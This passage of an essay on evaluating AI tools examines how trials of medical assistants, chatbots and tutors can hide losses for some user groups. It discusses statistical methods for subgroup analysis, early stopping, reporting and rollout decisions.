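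Deaths and hospital stays were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without it. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, and the upper end would mean about three extra deaths or hospital stays per 1,000 patients. The researchers note that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

Independent reviewers judged that the assistant had caused none of these events. When researchers see no cases of a harm, a common rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

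highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of patients = 3 / 4,693 ≈ 1 in 1,560

A health system with a million similar visits could still have about 640 serious harms. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be below 5%. This estimate assumes that reviewers would recognize a harm the assistant had caused, which is difficult if the assistant failed to mention a diagnosis.

Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal and rated its advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% of them. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the cases, and the experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Patients in these cases were probably more likely to miss out on good advice than to be harmed by bad advice.

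One secondary result might indicate harm. Officers with AI identified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it (p = 0.023). The researchers suggest that AI led to some patients being reclassified from "at risk" to already having diabetes. But almost the same number of patients were diagnosed with diabetes in each group, 32 with AI and 33 without it, which does not obviously support this explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many secondary outcomes.

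### Loneliness and dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three types of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice). All nine resulting groups used a chatbot.

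Participants became slightly less lonely during the trial but also spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, holidays or the season could explain both changes. For the same reason, the trial can't show who would have been better off without a chatbot, though it can compare types of chatbot use.

Differences in loneliness between conversation types and between voice and text were tiny. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a four-point scale (about 0.04 SD) compared with freely chosen topics. Loneliness was 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice than with text and 0.03 points lower with the expressive voice. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment may have biased the results because people spent more time with the voice versions.

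The p-values also look too small for a trial of this size. With about 327 people per arm and a correlation of 0.88 between loneliness at the start and end, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.03 points. A difference of 0.04 points would then have a p-value of about 0.16, but the researchers report 0.005. They may have counted repeated records from the same person as separate observations.

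The trial also compared many subgroups. People who form strong attachments or avoid their emotions ended the trial lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before ended it more dependent on the chatbot. Women socialized less than men. The trial checked six such traits and five perceptions of the chatbot against four outcomes, for a total of 44 tests. About two of these would be significant by chance alone, but several p-values are below 0.001, so chance probably doesn't explain all the results.

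More fundamentally, these results are not subgroup effects, because people who avoid their emotions might have become lonelier over the same four weeks without a chatbot. The comparison between voices is more informative because researchers assigned them randomly. People who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points lonelier than others, about 0.2 SD. But this result was exploratory and needs another trial.

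The researchers also report that personal conversations reduced socializing among people who already socialized little. However, the coefficient is negative, so if they coded it like their other results, the effect was worse for people who socialized more.

### Did heavy use make people lonelier?

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. People chose how long to chat, so this comparison was not randomized. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

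A published commentary argues that lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. It suggests analyzing the change in loneliness instead of loneliness at the end. But Fang and colleagues had already adjusted for loneliness at the start:

final loneliness = a + b × starting loneliness + c × daily use

Subtracting starting loneliness from both sides gives:

change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × starting loneliness + c × daily use

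Both equations give the same estimate for c, the link with daily use, so the commentary's proposed remedy makes no difference if the analysis still adjusts for starting loneliness. The commentary's main objection is still right, because a single questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and people whose lives get worse during a trial may turn to a chatbot more often.

The commentary emphasizes that participants became less lonely on average. But there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so this result is no better evidence of benefit than the heavy-use result is of harm. The commentary itself warns that a lack of clear evidence of harm does not show that chatbots are safe.

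In a study that followed adults for a year, lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

Some newer experiments have better comparisons. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes one in which students felt less lonely after texting with another student, while chatting with a supportive chatbot worked no better than keeping a journal. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggested that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier.

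### Giving up AI for two weeks

Trials can also measure AI's effects on users by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked the assistants. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company.

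The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between people who stopped for fourteen days and those who stopped for one day. The intervals are calculated from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |

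Stopping AI use had no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or time spent working. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of AI. Ordinary use may therefore make people slightly lonelier by replacing everyday conversations.

Uneven dropout makes the result less certain. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who received a much smaller bonus. If the extra people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, a rough calculation suggests that a gap of about 0.1 SD between them would make the main result nonsignificant, but only a gap of about 0.7 SD would explain the whole effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout.

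They also tested whether the effect varied with two measures of earlier use. Daily time spent with AI made no difference (p = 0.97), which is further reason to doubt that minutes of use predict who is at risk. But people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped (p = 0.021), a result that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for two tests. AI may replace more conversations over time, or early adopters may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure.

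The main article reports no test of whether people who were lonelier at the start benefited more from stopping. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a study of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in which users with few offline relationships felt lonelier after seeking emotional support. That fits the idea that isolated people are harmed most, but these users may have sought support because their lives were already getting worse.

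Even a test comparing the effects on the lonelier and less lonely halves of participants, split by initial loneliness, would probably have missed a realistic difference. The standard error of that difference would be twice that of the average effect, so the test would have had 80% power only if the two effects differed by at least 0.25 SD, two and a half times the average effect.

Some people may also be worse off without AI. In written comments, 42% of people who stopped using AI for fourteen days described better social interactions, 42% reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. These are self-reports, not measured effects. The experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out many of those who depend on it most.

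## How should trials and rollouts protect those who lose?

Protecting people whom an AI tool might harm starts before the trial, when researchers decide whom to recruit and how large a loss would count as harm. During the trial, they can watch for losses in particular groups and stop early. Afterwards, someone has to decide who gets the tool. That decision depends partly on how much weight losses deserve, which a trial cannot measure.

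### Planning for possible losers

In the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with 16 experts, researchers mostly recruited people who were easy to reach, through partner organizations, social media or direct invitations. These samples can easily miss the people a tool is most likely to harm.

Researchers can decide whom to recruit by considering how the tool might do damage. If an AI adviser mixes good and bad suggestions, the people at risk are those who can't tell them apart. A short test of judgment before the trial would then be more useful than a record of age or gender. Experience with AI matters too. One expert expected people who had never used generative AI to gain little at first, but perhaps much more after six months. Some experts suggest screening for AI skills or giving everyone an introduction, but either could hide losses among people who will later get the tool without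 training.

The next step is to recruit more of the people at risk. Suppose they make up 20% of a university's students, and the university can afford a trial with 800. A representative sample would include 160 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on them would extend about 0.31 SD on either side of the estimate. If the university recruits 400 students at risk and 400 others, this shrinks to 0.20 SD. Researchers can still calculate the average for the whole university by using the groups' real shares:

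average effect = 0.20 × effect on students at risk + 0.80 × effect on the others

The interval for this average widens only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16 SD on either side.

Some medical trials narrow their focus at interim checks to patients who seem to benefit. *A Precision Trial Case Study for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) describes one such trial for sleep apnea. Narrowing the focus can show sooner whether a treatment works for those patients, but it reveals less about whom the treatment harms.

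Researchers should also randomize separately within each group, as some of Paskov and colleagues' experts do for earlier AI experience. If a trial includes 22 people at risk, there is a 13% chance that coin flips will put 15 or more of them in the same arm. Randomizing within the group puts 11 in each. Without this, AI use can overlap completely with doctors' experience, as it did in *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation*, an observational study of a tool for choosing doses of fertility drugs. The researchers could not tell whether AI made up for inexperience, so they recommend varying AI use among doctors with similar experience.

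Some trials change each participant's chance of getting a treatment as results come in. In *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a version that guarantees every treatment a minimum share of each subgroup. They tested it only on synthetic data. The guarantee helps researchers learn about every group, but some people will keep getting a treatment that seems to harm their group. The design limits the chance of picking the wrong treatment on average across all participants, not for each group separately. With a limit of 5%, it could be wrong half the time for a group that makes up 10% of participants, as long as it made no mistakes for everyone else.

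Researchers also need to decide how large a loss counts as harm. Suppose they choose 3 points on an exam marked out of 100. An interval from −8 to −4 would then show harm to a group, and one from −2 to +6 would rule it out. In the earlier tutor trial, the interval for students with low grades ran from −5.8 to +0.8, which does neither. The university should decide beforehand how it will respond to an unclear result, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat one as reassuring.

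Experts cited by Paskov and colleagues also worry that developers may update a model in the middle of a trial. This could distort subgroup comparisons. If people at risk are harder to recruit and join later, they may use a different version from everyone else. The paper recommends that developers keep a fixed version available until the trial ends. To limit AI use in the control group, experts suggest restricted laptops and an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

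### Stopping early when a tool harms one group

Researchers can check the results of a long trial while it is running and stop it if the treatment is doing harm. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so they use stopping tests, which require stronger evidence than an ordinary significance test. These tests are usually applied only to the average effect.

In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed 10% of them by 1 SD and had no effect on the rest. A standard test halfway through stopped the trial less than 20% of the time. The average harm across all participants was 0.1 SD, or about 1.6 standard errors at that point, and the test required 2.37. Among the roughly 100 people in the harmed group by then, the effect would have been about 5 standard errors.

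Researchers often don't know which people belong to the harmed group, so Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously) to estimate it from the data. The outcome must measure something bad, such as errors or side effects, so a positive effect means harm. Each check has four steps:

1. A model, such as a causal forest, predicts the effect on each participant from their traits. It leaves out that participant's own outcome, so that people don't count as harmed just because they had bad luck.
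2. Each participant gets a weight, which is roughly the probability that the treatment harms people like them by more than a small amount, δ.
3. Researchers apply an ordinary stopping test to the weighted outcomes, so people whom the treatment probably doesn't harm hardly count.
4. If the result crosses the test's threshold, the researchers decide whether to stop.

The formula for the weight is:

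weight = 1 − Φ((δ − predicted effect) / standard error of the prediction)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If δ is 0.1 SD, someone with a predicted harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. Someone with a predicted harm of zero and a standard error of 0.1 gets 0.16.

Adam and colleagues then simulated trials of 4,000 people with checks after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. When the treatment harmed one eighth of participants, CLASH stopped trials more often than standard tests. It also did better than SUBTLE, an earlier method for finding harm in unknown groups. When the harm was large, CLASH stopped about as many trials as a test that used only people from the harmed group. When the treatment harmed nobody, CLASH caused no more false alarms than the other methods.

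They also applied CLASH to a technology company's experiment with a software update, which had 500,000 participants in eight regions. The update made the user experience much worse in one region, slightly worse in three and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 participants, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000, compared with 60,000 for a standard test and 80,000 for SUBTLE.

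Many AI trials are too small for CLASH. It performed poorly in simulations with 200 participants because each check included only 10 to 20 people from the harmed group. It is better suited to large product experiments.

Early stopping also requires an outcome that shows harm during the trial. In the Turkish school trial, practice scores would have been falsely reassuring. In a term-long trial, a school could give students short tests without AI every few weeks.

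After a warning from CLASH, Adam and colleagues suggest that researchers might stop the whole trial if the harm is serious, stop it only for the harmed group if the harm is milder, or continue if the harm is trivial compared with the possible benefit. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) describes a medical trial design that can end enrollment in one subgroup and continue it in others. Researchers who stop one group early have to reweight the data to estimate the average effect for everyone. They will also tend to overestimate the loss in that group, because trials stop when results look especially bad.

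*GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that lets researchers check results as often as they like, after a minimum number of participants, to test whether the effect is zero for everyone. On data from the French job-counselling trial described earlier, the method usually detected an effect within 10,000 people. A simpler test of eight groups defined by age, education and gender could miss the effect completely, because gains and losses within a group can cancel out. But detecting an effect may mean only that some group benefits.

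### What trials should publish

Readers can judge whether a tool harms a group only if researchers publish more than the average effect. A useful report would include:

- the effect and confidence interval for every planned subgroup, whether or not they are significant
- the difference between subgroups, with its own interval
- how many other groups the researchers looked at
- dropout in each arm of each subgroup
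- bounds on the fraction harmed, which *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) recommends as a complement to subgroup averages
- the number of people, average outcome and SD in each arm of each subgroup, so that others can pool the results

Pooling small trials can reveal effects that no single one could detect. In a trial with 22 people at risk, the interval for the effect on them extends about 0.84 SD on either side of the estimate. Combining ten such trials would narrow it to about 0.26 SD on either side, if the tools and groups were similar enough to compare.

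Few studies report this much. *The Average Is Nobody's Result* (Floyd, 2026), a self-published count, covers 255 abstracts about AI that helps doctors find growths called adenomas during a colonoscopy. Only 21 gave the effect separately for different groups of doctors, such as experts and beginners. Eight of these gave an estimate for every group, and none tested whether the groups differed. Some full papers may contain more, but none of the nine Floyd could check did.

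Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about who benefits from AI if they don't test whether the gains differ between groups. In one study, senior doctors' detection rate rose from 51.7% to 59.6% with AI (p = 0.02), and junior doctors' rose from 56.2% to 62.9% (p = 0.12). The researchers concluded that AI was associated with better detection by experienced doctors, but the two gains differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

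Researchers running a trial in Galicia, Spain, did better by planning the split between weaker and stronger doctors in advance and reporting intervals. AI raised the detection rate of weaker doctors from 45.5% to 52.1%. Among stronger doctors, the rate was 65.9% without AI and 63.5% with it, a ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.88 to 1.05). AI may therefore have made no difference to the stronger doctors or lowered their detection rate by as much as 12%.

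Sharing data also lets others look for losses later. Floyd describes a study in which 50 radiologists read 180 mammograms with and without computer assistance. On average, the assistance had no detectable effect. In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the results. With assistance, the 44 less accurate radiologists found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most accurate found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the hardest ones. The reanalysis was exploratory, and six radiologists are very few, but it found a possible loss that the average did not show.

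The peer-reviewed *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that only 122 of 268 studies reported participants' sex. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, also peer-reviewed, found that 8 of 121 studies reported how well a model worked for different groups or took steps to reduce bias. Neither review counted how often trials reported an AI tool's effect separately for different groups of users.

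Evidence from outside AI suggests that researchers especially neglect education and literacy when they compare effects across groups. *Systematic Evaluation of How Indicators of Inequity and Disadvantage Are Measured* looked at reviews that combine the results of many health studies. Eleven reviews planned to compare groups by education and none did, while 91 planned to compare age groups and 30 did. One likely reason is that the original studies did not publish the necessary data. None of the British trials in *Equity and inclusion in UK adult social care* compared effects by literacy.

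Reporting guidelines could help. According to Floyd, the CONSORT-AI guideline for trials of medical AI asks researchers to state how much expertise users need and encourages them to compare performance across patient groups. It does not ask them to report effects by type of user.

### How LinkedIn checks its experiments for inequality

The professional network LinkedIn has measured inequality in thousands of product experiments. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how it uses the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare income distributions. If x is a measure of how much a person uses the site, such as their number of visits, then:

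Atkinson index = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of x)

The number ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two people make 4 and 16 visits, an average of 10. The square roots are 2 and 4, which average 3, and 3² = 9. The index is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, so this decision-maker would give up 10% of all visits to have the rest shared equally.

LinkedIn compares the inequality index between the two arms of each experiment. Every month, a team reviews the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and talks to the people who ran them. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no average effect often still affected some users. The company canceled one such change, which promoted a feature. The change did not reduce average use of the rest of the site, but it made engagement more unequal.

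The index doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. If the two people's visits change from 4 and 16 to 5 and 40, the index rises even though both visit more. If they instead change to 9 and 11, the index falls almost to zero even though the second person visits less.

LinkedIn later added automatic alerts for changes in how equally groups such as men and women use the site. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes a program of more than 100 experiments that aimed to get people to visit more often. The company withheld all the changes from 2% of members as a comparison group. An alert led analysts to use a causal tree to search for affected groups. Among previously inactive members, the program led men to visit more, while women seemed to visit less. The difference had faded by January 2022, perhaps because of later changes.

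Developers of AI assistants could run similar checks, but they would need better outcome measures than the number of visits. Someone who visits a chatbot less often may be better off, as the experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks suggests.

### Who should get the tool?

Suppose a trial shows that an AI tool would raise the scores of 70% of students by 4 points and lower those of the other 30% by 3. A real trial could not measure individual effects this exactly, but the example makes the options easier to compare. The average effect is:

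0.70 × 4 − 0.30 × 3 = 2.8 − 0.9 = +1.9

The university can give the tool to everyone, to nobody, or only to students whom a model predicts will gain. It can also try to redesign the tool. In the table, a model with 80% accuracy correctly classifies 80% of the students who would gain and 80% of those who would lose. The redesign is assumed to remove all losses but halve the gains.

| Option | Average change | Average if losses count three times | Students worse off | Students denied a gain |
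|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it | 0 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Everyone gets it | +1.90 | +0.10 | 30% | 0% |
| Predicted gainers, 70% accuracy | +1.69 | +1.15 | 9% | 21% |
| Predicted gainers, 80% accuracy | +2.06 | +1.70 | 6% | 14% |
| Everyone gets redesigned tool | +1.40 | +1.40 | 0% | 0% |

If only the average matters, using the 70% accurate model to select students is worse than giving the tool to everyone, because too many students who would gain from the tool don't get it. Selection raises the average only if the model's accuracy exceeds about 76%. If losses count three times as much as gains, even the 70% accurate model is much better than giving the tool to everyone.

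**Maximizing the average** produces the largest total gain. It can be fair in the long run if different people lose each time. After ten such tools, each student would be 19 points ahead on average. But if the same 30% lose every time, they end up 30 points behind where they started, while everyone else gains 40. This is a real risk if the losses come from a lasting disadvantage, such as poor reading.

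**Giving losses extra weight.** Counting losses more heavily than gains reflects the widespread view that a university has a stronger duty not to harm students than to help them, but the choice of weight is somewhat arbitrary. The university would give the tool to everyone if losses counted three times as much as gains, but not if they counted 3.2 times as much. The rule also favors whatever is already in place. If losses counted four times as much, a university without the tool would not introduce it, but one that already had it would keep it, because withdrawing it would take 4 points from 70% of students.

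**Harming no group.** This rule forbids giving the tool to any group that does worse with it on average. It is easy to explain, and trials can estimate group averages. Adam and colleagues defend a similar standard for trials, based on the medical principle of doing no harm. But if the university has to make the same choice for everyone, the rule could deny everyone else a large benefit because one small group would lose slightly. Setting in advance how large a loss must be to count as harm makes this less likely.

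The rule also protects only groups that the university can identify. If the 30% who lose are spread evenly across all measured groups, the rule allows the tool for everyone. With the 80% accurate model, the students predicted to lose would lose an average of 0.4 points, so the rule would exclude them. With the 70% accurate model, the students predicted to lose would gain an average of 0.5 points, so they would get the tool even though half of them would lose 3 points.

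I would not expect any rule to settle the choice by itself.

### The costs of choosing people by their traits

Targeting is unfair to people the model misclassifies. If the model is 80% accurate, the university would refuse the tool to 38% of students, and more than a third of those students would have gained 4 points from it. Targeting may also be discriminatory if the model uses age, gender or race, a concern that Gan and colleagues raise about experiments too.

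Targeting can also widen gaps. If the students who lose were already behind, giving the tool only to the other students widens the gap by 4 points. Giving it to everyone would widen the gap by 7 points, so the gap alone is not a reason to prefer a full rollout.

Predictions also require personal data. The university would have to collect grades and working hours, and keep a list of students it expects to do badly with the tool. Classmates might guess that someone without access has low grades. A more private option is a short questionnaire that advises students whether to use the tool and stores no answers. But students might ignore the advice, and METR's first trial of programmers showed that people can believe AI helps them when it slows them down.

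A rollout can sometimes target tasks instead of people. Among the radiologists described earlier, the size of the AI's error predicted harm much better than experience did. A hospital could switch off AI for the kinds of findings it often gets wrong, without collecting data on its radiologists.

Redesigning the tool avoids singling anyone out, and the guarded tutor in Turkey shows that a redesign can remove an average loss. But the redesigned tool needs a new trial, because it may help less or harm different people. Withholding the tool from everyone makes most sense when the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse. Even then, students may turn to other chatbots, so the university should compare its tool with what students would use without it.

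### Watching for harm after the rollout

A gradual rollout can provide more evidence. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts points out that companies often release products in stages anyway, which gives researchers a cheap comparison between people who have the tool and people still waiting for it. The comparison is most reliable if the order is random. A university could randomize which departments get the tool first and pause the rollout if students at risk start to do worse.

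Users can also report problems. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes repeatedly testing whether a group makes up a larger share of harm reports than expected. Correcting for the number of groups tested delays an alarm only modestly. But this method detects only harms that people notice and report. Students who learn less because a chatbot does their exercises may not realize it until the exam, so a university would also need to keep comparing their results with those of students who don't yet have the tool.
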